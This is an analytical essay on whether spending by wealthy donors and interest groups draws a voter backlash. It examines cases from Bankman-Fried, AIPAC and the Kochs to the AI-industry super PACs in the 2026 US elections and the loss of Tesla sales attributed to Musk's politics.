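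Flynn had problems besides his donor. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he annoyed environmentalists by criticising efforts to protect the spotted owl. Salinas was a state legislator who happened to be running an advert about abortion rights when the Supreme Court's draft opinion overturning *Roe v. Wade* leaked. Two other candidates, Cody Reynolds and Matt West, spent their own cryptocurrency fortunes and finished third and sixth, so candidates with a lot of money lost this race even when they had no outside donor behind them.

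The cost per vote is also a misleading measure of backlash. Flynn had no political record and would hardly have beaten seven other Democrats without the adverts, so the money probably won him more votes than it lost him. It could still have stopped him from winning if the headlines put off the voters he needed at the end.

### Billionaires against Zohran Mamdani

Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist who wanted an extra 2% tax on New Yorkers earning over $1 million, ran for mayor of New York City in 2025. Super PACs spent $30.1 million on the primary. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) found that 89% of this went to supporting former governor Andrew Cuomo or opposing Mamdani. Mamdani won the primary, and Cuomo stayed in the race as an independent. Super PACs then spent another $28.4 million on Cuomo's behalf in the general election, which Mamdani won by 9.4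 points. Fortune (2025) reported that Forbes had counted about 26 billionaires and rich families who had given at least $100,000.

Mamdani made the donors part of his case. In a Forbes video of an October rally, he names the investor Bill Ackman and the cosmetics heir Ronald Lauder, says that they called his movement an existential threat, and tells the crowd that they are right. Bloomberg Government's *NYC Elite Who Derided Mamdani Make Overture to Mayor-Elect* (2025) quotes him joking that Ackman was spending more against him than he would ever tax Ackman. The donors' interest in the result was obvious because he was proposing to raise their taxes.

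New York City's disclosure rules helped opponents by making super PACs list their top three donors on each advert. Citizens Union's *Super PACs in the 2025 New York City General Election* (2025) describes how candidates used those names in their messages and in debates during the primary. In the general election, many large donors gave through intermediaries instead. One of these, Put NYC First, passed nearly all of its $8.6 million to seven pro-Cuomo super PACs, whose adverts could then list it in place of its own donors. It looks as though some donors thought their names were hurting Cuomo, though they may have pooled their money for convenience.

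Mamdani could also afford to answer the attacks. The city adds public money to small donations from residents, and he reached the limit on private fundraising two months before election day. Citizens Union credits this system for much of his success, but the group campaigns for such systems and would be inclined to credit them.

The result itself offers little evidence of a backlash. Mamdani was the Democratic nominee in a very Democratic city, and Cuomo had resigned as governor over sexual harassment allegations. The previous Democratic nominee, Eric Adams, had won by nearly 40 points in 2021, when no other prominent Democrat was on the ballot. The super PACs spent $13 million attacking Mamdani and may well have reduced his lead. The race does show that a candidate can win despite nearly $30 million of hostile spending if he has his party's nomination and his campaign has enough money.

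### AIPAC in the Democratic primaries

AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, has become a target in Democratic primaries. In September 2025 the polling firm Upswing Strategies asked 850 Democratic voters in competitive districts in Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania about candidates it backs. Prager, writing for Common Dreams, reports that 48% agreed they "could never support" a candidate funded by AIPAC or the pro-Israel lobby, including 28% who agreed strongly. Another 40% could see themselves supporting such a candidate, especially if they agreed with the candidate on most other issues, but only 10% felt strongly.

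AIPAC's candidates won more often than not in 2026. Hardly any of them would have won contested primaries if 48% of primary voters had really refused to support them, so many of the 48% must either not have known about the money or have voted for the candidate anyway. The poll still affected what politicians did. Prager reports that it circulated among campaigns in more than half a dozen competitive primaries, and that Representative Seth Moulton, who was running for the Senate in Massachusetts, promised to return AIPAC's donations.

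The most commonly cited example of donor spending backfiring is New Jersey's special House primary in February 2026. AIPAC's super PAC, United Democracy Project, spent $2.3 million attacking Tom Malinowski, a former congressman who calls himself pro-Israel but was open to putting conditions on some US aid. The Jerusalem Post reports that the adverts did not mention Israel. One attacked his vote for a 2019 bill that included money for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Analilia Mejia, a progressive and a much stronger critic of Israel, beat him by 889 votes, 29.1% to 27.7% (Fox, 2026, *Malinowski concedes NJ-11 primary to Mejia, blaming ‘massive flood of dark money’*). She later won the seat.

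Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Progressive Mejia Scores Upset Democratic Primary Win* (2026) reports that the spending "appeared to backfire". It did, but probably not because voters were punishing AIPAC. The adverts told Democrats that Malinowski had been soft on ICE, and anyone who believed them would naturally turn to the most progressive candidate, even without knowing who had paid. The money apparently moved votes, but in a field of eleven they went to the wrong candidate for AIPAC's purposes. Patrick Murray, a New Jersey pollster, gave JNS a different explanation, that Democrats wanted someone who would stand up to Trump more strongly.

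AIPAC lost a potential ally in Malinowski, who blamed it for his defeat and said he would oppose any candidate it backed in the next primary. United Democracy Project called the result an "anticipated possibility". AIPAC could afford the mistake because its two committees had $124 million available at the start of the year.

Campaigning against AIPAC's money had failed before. Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York made it a central theme of his 2024 primary and lost by 17 points, after AIPAC's super PAC, United Democracy Project, spent more than $14 million against him. Campaigning against a donor is even harder when opponents can't identify who it is. Susheela Jayapal, a progressive running for the House in Oregon, lost her primary the same year after a new group spent at least $3.25 million attacking her. The group had still not named a donor the day before the vote, according to Salem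 Reporter's *Dexter, Bynum clinch Democratic nods in Oregon congressional primaries*.

### The Koch brothers and Climate 200

The Democrats' campaign against Charles and David Koch in 2014 was bigger than any of these, but it failed. The brothers owned Koch Industries, an oil and chemicals conglomerate, and their political network was spending heavily against Democratic senators. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, attacked them repeatedly from the Senate floor and called them "un-American". The party's Senate campaign committee adopted the slogan "The GOP is addicted to Koch". Republicans gained nine seats that November and took control of the Senate.

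Roughly half of voters had never heard of the Kochs or had no opinion of them, so Democrats had to spend time and money making the brothers famous before they could use them against anyone. Some candidates tried to tie the Kochs to local issues. In Michigan, Gary Peters campaigned against the piles of petroleum coke that a Koch company had stored beside the Detroit River, and he won by 13 points. In Alaska, Mark Begich ran adverts about a refinery the Kochs were closing, and he lost by 2 points. Michigan had voted for Barack Obama twice and Alaska had not, which probably explains more of the difference than the adverts do.

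In Australia's 2022 election, the governing centre-right Liberal Party tried this tactic against Climate 200, a fund that was open about what it was doing. Climate 200 raised about A$13 million from more than 11,000 donors for independent candidates who wanted stronger climate policy. Its founder, Simon Holmes à Court, is a clean-energy investor and the son of the country's first billionaire. The Liberals called the candidates "fake independents" and portrayed Holmes à Court as their puppet master. Six new independents backed by Climate 200 still took seats from the Liberals, and one of them defeated the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg.

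In theory, these candidates were vulnerable to a funding penalty, since they had no party label to outweigh it. But they stood in well-off districts where many people agreed with the fund about climate change, and they could point to thousands of small donors. They openly defended taking the money, so the Liberals had nothing to expose. Australia also requires its citizens to vote, so an unpopular donor can do less to raise turnout on the other side.

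Openness alone does not protect a rich donor or make his money effective. In the same election, the mining billionaire Clive Palmer openly put more than A$100 million of his company's money into his own party, which won one Senate seat.

### What makes a donor a liability

| Donor and race | How well known the donor was | Other causes of the result | Donor's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Wisconsin 2025 | Famous and unpopular | Reaction against Trump's party | Lost |
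| Bankman-Fried, Oregon 2022 | Little known before the race | Inexperienced candidate | Lost |
| Billionaires, New York 2025 | Several familiar names | Democratic city, damaged alternative | Lost |
| AIPAC, New Jersey 2026 | Well known to Democrats | Crowded field | Stopped its target, got a worse opponent |
| Kochs, US Senate 2014 | Half of voters had no view | Midterm under Obama | Won |
| Climate 200, Australia 2022 | Founder fairly well known | Unpopular government | Won |

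Whether voters recognise the donor seems to matter a lot. Crawford could say "Elon" and voters knew whom she meant, while Reid had to explain who the Kochs were. An organisation can be recognisable enough, as AIPAC is among Democrats, but a person is easier to put in a slogan. A donor can also become known through the race itself, since few Oregon voters can have had an opinion of Bankman-Fried before they saw the television ads he funded.

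Opponents also need to be able to point to something the donor did. Musk's million-dollar cheques were more useful to them than his adverts, because handing cheques to voters looks like buying an election even to people who know nothing about campaign finance. Douglas Reich, the Republican chairman in the county where Musk held his rally, called him an "American hero" but told The Washington Times that the way he got involved had caused "a little bit" of a negative reaction.

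Opponents can attack a donor more easily when the donor has a clear interest in the outcome. Tesla had a lawsuit that might reach the court, and Mamdani's opponents faced a tax rise. Bankman-Fried had no obvious stake in an Oregon House seat, but this didn't protect him. OPB asked in a story what a crypto tycoon wanted with the district, and voters could guess at his motive. Climate 200, by contrast, benefited because many voters shared its stated aim.

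Opponents also need money to get the attack to voters. Crawford had $33.7 million and Mamdani had public funds. Most candidates who face a big outside donor have neither, which may be the main reason donors rarely become an issue. The Democrats had plenty of money in 2014 and still lost, so being able to afford the attack does not guarantee a win.

### The donors nobody remembers

In nearly all of these races, other conditions favoured the winning side. Crawford ran against the president's party in a spring election, when the people who vote lean Democratic, and Mamdani had the Democratic nomination in New York. The Democrats who attacked the Kochs were defending Senate seats in a bad year for their party. Attacking the donor may have moved the vote by a few points in each case, but the results would look much the same if it had no effect.

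People also remember these cases because something dramatic happened. Suppose large donors intervene in 200 races and voters do not care who the donors are. If the donors' candidates win half the time, 100 will still lose, and journalists will write about the defeats that involve a famous donor and a gleeful opponent. A donor who spends $2 million on a House primary and wins without attracting attention does not become a case study.

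Donors choose which races to fund and opponents choose when to attack them, which biases the record in different directions. Republicans sought outside money for Schimel because he needed help, so the donor ended up backing a candidate who was likely to lose. If rich donors are often asked to help in hard races, their money will look less effective than it is, while money given to safe incumbents will look more effective. Opponents tend to attack a donor when their polling suggests it will work, so those races are not typical either.

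Musk's defeat in Wisconsin in 2025 is not enough on its own to show that a visible billionaire hurts a candidate. In the autumn of 2024 he spent more than $200 million helping Trump, sent paid canvassers across Wisconsin, and gave million-dollar prizes to people who signed a petition. Trump won the state by about 30,000 votes. Five months later Musk used much the same methods there, and his candidate lost by 10 points. The first election had a presidential turnout and Trump on the ballot, and by the second Musk had become a much more controversial figure in government. The 2024 result alone would support the opposite conclusion, that a visible billionaire is an asset, about as well.

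A fairer test would start by listing, before the votes are counted, every race in which an outside donor spent more than a fixed amount. Researchers could then compare races in which opponents named the donor with similar races in which they didn't. Better still, a campaign could send leaflets about the donor to randomly chosen households and leaflets on another subject to the rest, then compare how the two groups say they voted.

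## AI-industry money in the 2026 US elections

AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which takes the figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the money came from two networks that disagree about how to regulate AI. Nearly all their candidates won their primaries, but most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost in November. Neither result alone shows how much the money mattered.

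### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed some months later to counter it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards, and more support for state laws |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and staff at several AI companies |
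| Amount raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

Both totals are the groups' own figures, the first reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and the second in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future's smaller donors include the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. On the other side, Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

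CNBC reports that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from using the company's $20 million gift for elections. The gift can still help candidates indirectly, because the nonprofit remains free to spend other donors' money on them.

Despite their rivalry, the two sides agree on some policy. Both want some rules, including protections for children online. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group supports the signed version of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to soften the bill's penalties and reporting requirements before she signed it. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, would accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it were comprehensive enough.

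Carson made a version of the backlash claim at the start of the campaign, saying in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million and 15%. By late June, however, super PACs on his side, which favours AI safety rules, had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by those favouring lighter regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

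### What two polls asked about AI money

BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms* reports that a poll commissioned by Politico surveyed 2,035 adults between April 11 and 14, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The polling firm, Public First, is unrelated to Carson's network of the same name.

Only 9% of respondents had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association, according to Politico's article, reposted by Viral Trends Report. When asked who was spending the most on the midterms, respondents most often named the oil and gas industry (29%), which was incorrect. When so few people have heard of a donor, its support would barely hurt a candidate, even if those who knew about it penalized the candidate heavily.

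The 9% figure could be too low, because awareness probably rose after April, when the most heavily publicised AI race took place, and because voters can learn that "AI billionaires" are backing a candidate without hearing the name of a super PAC. It could also be too high, because people who have heard of Leading the Future may not know which candidates it supports.

The pollsters also asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates backed by different groups. People were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI regulation than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and tech companies. Politico suggested that this scepticism could turn into a backlash against the spending.

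However, the match-ups don't measure a funding penalty, because the descriptions told people what each group wanted. Anyone who favours regulating AI had a good reason to prefer the second candidate, whatever they thought of outside money. Respondents also leaned towards candidates whose backers wanted to protect the environment, so a group's backing evidently didn't hurt a candidate if people liked the group's aims. A test of the penalty would keep the candidate's position on AI the same and vary only whether AI companies were paying to support the candidate.

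The second poll, from October, is the source of the claim that AI money is more toxic than AIPAC's. Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants AI companies held to account, surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, three states with close Senate races. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres.

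The comparison with AIPAC comes from Charles Blaettler, political director of the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that was campaigning against AI money at the time. He told the magazine Inc. that AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC". Guardrails Action is part of the Guardrails Alliance. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) put the comparison in its headline.

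As Landymore reports it, the poll question describes a donation to a candidate, which super PACs cannot legally make. The result probably overstates how much super PAC support would hurt a candidate, because voters seem to blame candidates less for outside spending than for donations they accept. People can also tell a pollster they would be "less likely" to vote for someone without having to act on it, and most AIPAC-backed candidates won despite a poll with similarly negative results.

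Blaettler may still be right about the ranking among voters as a whole, though AIPAC's money could be the bigger problem in a Democratic primary. AIPAC is unpopular mainly among Democrats, while similar shares of Harris voters (49%) and Trump voters (46%) told Politico's pollsters that AI was developing too quickly.

### Primaries and the art of picking winners

The networks' first real contests came in early March. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries in Texas, spending $747,000 to support Chris Gober and $511,000 to support Jessica Steinmann. Public First did less well that night. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that three of its Texas candidates went to runoffs, while Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom it supported with $1.6 million, led by little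 more than 1,000 votes.

Two weeks later, the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, according to Fortune (2026). Most of those losses must have been crypto's. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by July had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had lost one of the 11 races in which it had backed candidates.

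A donor can get a record like this without affecting any result. A group that backs 26 candidates, each with a 90% chance of winning anyway, should expect 23 or 24 wins even if its money has no effect, and it would get 25 or more about a quarter of the time. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a tech trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

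The cryptocurrency industry had already used what White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group gives small sums to near-certain winners, which buys loyalty and improves its win rate. In 2024, the industry's advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

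White's tracker in *Election results* covers primaries for 88 of the seats where AI and crypto super PACs spent. The spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of their $133.8 million went to the winning side. They must have spent much more per race in the contests they lost, which may be because they spent small sums on safe candidates and large ones on close races.

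The money may still have helped in some primaries. Gober ran in a crowded field and relied heavily on American Mission's advertising. Later in the spring, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for three more Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, in districts where the primary would effectively decide the seat. President Trump had already endorsed two of the three, according to Fox News, so even in these races it would be hard to tell what the money added.

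There is little sign in these primaries that voters punished candidates for having AI-industry backing. Only one of the first 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future lost. A large penalty should have produced more losses, unless the candidates were all extremely safe or hardly any voters knew who was paying for the adverts. The second explanation is quite likely, since the adverts rarely mentioned AI.

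### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive election contest over AI this year was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, had pushed the RAISE Act through the New York legislature. Leading the Future made him its first target and began advertising against him in late 2025. Public First and its allies supported him, but he lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman.

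News outlets have published several totals for the race that measure different things. Rogelberg reports $19 million from all the super PACs that favour safety rules and $8 million from Leading the Future. Stan attributes about $15 million of the support for Bores to Public First alone. Sledge gives a combined $21.3 million for the main network on each side, which would leave about $13 million for Bores after subtracting Leading the Future's $8 million. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) puts the total at more than $29 million, counting tech groups more broadly.

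| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge: the two networks | about $13 million (implied) | about $8 million | $21.3 million |
| Stan: the two networks | about $15 million | $8.1 million | about $23 million |
| Rogelberg: Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
| WYSU: AI and tech groups | – | – | over $29 million |

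Sledge's and Stan's figures differ by about $2 million, which may be because of different filing dates. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future in every count that reports the two sides separately, by between 1.6 and 2.4 to one.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, thinks the attack helped Bores. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores' defeat, which he took as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible for the loss.

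This is an advocate's account, and it leaves out the $19 million. A little-known candidate who gets that much advertising should rise in the polls whether or not anybody resents his opponents' donors. The two explanations overlap, because some of the money came in response to the attack. Public First existed to oppose Leading the Future, but it drew on money from the same industry. In Wisconsin, Susan Crawford could raise millions from ordinary Democrats who were angry at Elon Musk. Much of the response on Bores's behalf came from a rival group of AI donors, which is much weaker evidence of public feeling.

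The super PACs' own polling didn't settle the question either. Earlier in the race, both sides gave polls to the newsletter Transformer, and each poll suggested that its sponsor's adverts were working. The results differed so much that Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* described the effect of the first $2.55 million as very unclear.

Lasher, the expected winner, took 39% of the vote with no large AI donor behind him. In his victory speech, he told both companies that he would not take his cues from them. The candidate with most of the AI money lost to one who had none, which could be read as a penalty for AI money in general. But Manhattan Democrats don't seem to have been voting against rich donors as such, since Lasher benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor.

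Leading the Future gained little on policy by defeating Bores. The winner, Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. The defeat may have mattered more as a warning to other politicians. White argues in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior congressman would have had little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates. That message was less clear because Bores lost narrowly to someone with much the same views.

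### The retreat before November

Both networks spent much less after the primaries. They had spent $50.7 million on those races, according to Sledge, who found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million, according to WIRED's reporting, which Stan summarises.

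Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had realised how much the public disliked the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. If he is right, the retreat is a form of backlash, because donors gave up some influence before voters could punish anyone for it.

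There are other reasons to avoid contested general elections. Money goes further in a primary, and a group that wants allies in both parties has little to gain from helping decide which one controls Congress. By the summer, Democrats looked likely to win control, so spending heavily for Republicans would have angered the party likely to write the next laws. The networks had also planned from the start to spend in primaries for safe seats. But a group that raises over $140 million to win elections and leaves $20 million unspent has probably changed its plans.

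Some of the pressure came from inside OpenAI. The super PAC Leading the Future had said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they did not give the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes a June message to staff, obtained by The New York Times, in which Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. He said he had no plans to give more.

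Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman had always said he gave in a personal capacity, but Axios still named OpenAI in its headline about Leading the Future's successful election night in March. In July, a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that credits pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's reversal. The claim is plausible, and his message supports the part about internal pressure. But the missed payment was due in the first quarter, before most voters had heard of the group, so fear of losing votes is unlikely to have been the main reason.

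Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treats this as an admission of failure. But Altman had an interest in distancing his company from an unpopular super PAC, and political spending can fail without driving voters away. So his remark is better evidence of how insiders saw the spending than of how it affected votes.

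Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that party strategists were advising Democratic candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had over $300 million to spend. A well-funded super PAC may therefore affect what candidates say about AI without buying any adverts.

Other Democrats took the opposite approach. In late October they began running $4 million of ads that used anxiety about AI against Republican incumbents in four swing House districts, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). The ads started less than a week before the election, too late for Democrats to learn much from them about how to run the rest of the campaign.

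### Darline Graham and the November results

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White counts nearly $4.1 million across the primary runoff and the general election. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

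A rough calculation suggests that the money probably didn't lose Graham the election. Earlier research on television put the price of a vote in a Senate race at about $200, so $4.1 million might buy some 20,000 votes. Roughly 1.7 million South Carolinians voted in 2022, and with similar turnout those votes would be a gain of about 1.2 points. If the funding penalty in a general election is about 2 points among people who know the source, around 60% of voters would have to know it before the money did net harm. Some of the money was spent on the runoff, so the real gain was probably smaller, and fewer voters would have to know the source to cancel it out. Andrews's nickname could also have spread widely, but it was about data centres and did not name a donor.

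The headline figures for November overstate how badly AI money did. On the morning after the election, White reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat. The AI money in the nine losses came to only about $7 million.

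The Senate races White lists are a useful check on whether Republicans with more AI money did worse.

| Senate race | AI money supporting the Republican | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan | just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine | $810,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska | $263,000 (in the primary) | Won |
| Iowa | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas | $81,000 | Lost |
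| Ohio | none listed | Lost |
| Texas | none listed | Lost |

Republican candidates lost both with $4 million of AI money and without any. Most of the money in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, while Public First's money went to Pete Ricketts in Nebraska. The Guardrails Action poll covered three states, Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Democrats won all three, but none of them had enough AI money for the results to confirm the poll.

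### Why the candidates lost

The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* survey had them 11 points ahead nationally. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, reports that they then did a little over four points better than public polling had suggested. *RE* (2026), a memo from The Bench, which recruits Democratic candidates, counts 33 Democrats who won or were leading in seats Trump had carried by at least 10 points. One was Adam Hamilton in Kansas, where $81,000 of AI money can't have made much difference either way.

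A Democratic wave also explains why both AI networks did badly with Republicans. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a primary in Alabama's 2nd district, but he lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favour. Public First did better when it was on the Democrats' side. In Colorado's 8th district, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, and Manny Rutinel unseated him.

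Ohio's results suggest how much the election year matters. In 2024, a crypto super PAC spent over $40 million against Sherrod Brown, and he lost. In 2026, the industry spent over $64 million, and he won. He faced a different opponent, but the change in the national mood is the obvious explanation. His win also suggests that the industry took too much credit for his 2024 loss.

Anger at data centres probably also contributed to the Democratic victories, as Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Stan reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day. These votes are better evidence of opinion about the industry than any candidate's defeat, because a ballot measure has no party label and no other issues attached.

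However, people can vote against a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills, without caring who funds a congressman. Measures against data centres are also most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. And a candidate can win despite taking the unpopular side of the issue. In a Republican House primary in Utah in June, Representative Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, who had attacked him over a huge proposed data centre that he had declined to oppose.

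Fear of losing jobs may have had some effect, since nearly half of the respondents to Politico's poll expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. But AI was not yet a leading issue for most voters. Rogelberg reports that it ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the research firm Blue Rose, even though it had risen in importance more than any other issue. After the election, David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the advocacy group Evitable, went further than most in a commentary listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page. He argued that voters want a pause on AI itself, but ballot measures about buildings can't show that they do.

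Voters may also have disliked what the candidates wanted to do about AI. AIPI's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races want guardrails on AI and 6% want no regulation. AIPI advocates for such rules, and a question that offers only "guardrails" or no regulation makes guardrails the easy choice. If positions on AI had decided races, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Too few of them ran in close races to tell whether they did, but the results so far don't suggest it.

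The remaining explanation, dislike of the money itself, has the least direct evidence. It requires voters to know about the donors, and no survey seems to have measured how many did in these races. It also has to account for the defeats of Republicans both with and without AI money. AI money could still have carried a penalty of a point or two in South Carolina. Researchers could test this by comparing AI-funded Republicans with other Republicans in places that voted the same way in 2024.

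Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its rival lost the general election race on which it had spent the most, but it spent most of its autumn money on safe seats that its candidates were likely to win. Republicans backed by Public First were also losing that night, so the results are weak evidence that voters were choosing between the two networks.

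### Races where AI money became an issue

A backlash should be easiest to find in the few races where someone attacked the money as AI money. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia spent months criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, after the White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. He won his race for the state Senate in June. His win suggests that a Republican can attack the industry and still win, but it doesn't show how many votes the criticism gained him.

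In North Carolina, progressives attacked AI money from Public First even though its safety-minded donors favour regulation. Andrabi (2026) wrote in The Nation about an AI-funded advert for Valerie Foushee and presented the industry as a successor to AIPAC, another rich lobby trying to shape Democratic primaries. Foushee had won by only a point, and the AI money could have lost her a modest number of votes.

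The race in North Carolina's 1st district was the clearest example of AI money meeting organised opposition. Leading the Future, which is funded by AI donors, spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in her Republican primary. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance, a group founded to fight AI money, spent $612,000 against her, and the Democrat, Don Davis, held the seat. Davis might well have won without any help, since he was an incumbent in a Democratic year.

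## Business costs for donors, and influence that needs no votes

People can also punish a donor for his politics outside elections. Customers can buy from somebody else, employees can object or leave, and legislators can ban the kind of gift he made. The best-measured example is Tesla, the carmaker run by Elon Musk, whose spending in Wisconsin became a campaign issue in 2025.

### Tesla's lost sales

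*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Musk's politics reduced Tesla's US sales by 1 million to 1.26 million cars from October 2022 to April 2025. Tesla sold roughly 1.5 million cars in the US in that period, so by that estimate its sales would otherwise have been 67% to 83% higher.

The study used monthly registrations of electric and hybrid cars in each county and compared counties by how they vote. An ageing model or a price change should affect Tesla's sales in Democratic and Republican counties in much the same way, while anger at Musk should reduce sales mainly in Democratic ones. A simple before-and-after comparison didn't work because Tesla's sales were already growing faster in Democratic counties before October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

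Gillingham and colleagues got around this in two ways. The first was to assume that the earlier trend would have continued. Before the Twitter purchase, the gap in monthly Tesla sales between a hypothetical all-Democratic county and an all-Republican one was widening by about 0.15 cars a month for every 10,000 vehicles on the road. Afterwards it shrank by about 0.05 a month. That change of 0.2 accumulates every month, and adds up to 1.02 million lost Tesla sales across the country. Sales of other electric and hybrid cars in Democratic counties sped up by almost exactly as much as Tesla's slowed down, so most of the lost buyers seem to have bought from a rival.

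The second method compared Tesla with those rival cars in the same counties. The gap between the two moved similarly in Democratic and Republican counties until the purchase, then diverged. Each lost buyer counts twice in this comparison, as Tesla's loss and as a rival's gain, so Gillingham and colleagues halved the difference, which gave the higher figure of 1.26 million.

Musk had offended Democrats, who were Tesla's best customers. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025. Republicans came to like him much more, but they don't seem to have bought many more Teslas as a result. By early 2025, Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without this backlash.

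These figures could be too high. Other carmakers were rapidly adding electric models after 2022. If Democrats, who buy more electric cars, were also quicker to try the new models, both methods would count some of those purchases as a reaction to Musk. The agreement between the two estimates does not rule out this error.

The study also doesn't isolate donations. It starts the clock at the Twitter purchase, well before Musk gave about $300 million to help Republicans in 2024, and it includes the layoffs at Twitter, the looser moderation of extremist posts and his job cutting federal agencies for Trump. Still, suppose that only a tenth of the lower estimate was due to the donations. That would be 100,000 cars, and at an assumed $40,000 each, Tesla would have lost $4 billion in revenue, over 13 times what he gave. (Revenue is not profit, and Musk owns only part of Tesla.)

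Business costs limited Musk's political spending only loosely, if at all. He said in May 2025 that he would spend a lot less on politics, then gave $15 million to Republican super PACs the following month. Tesla was still the world's most valuable carmaker.

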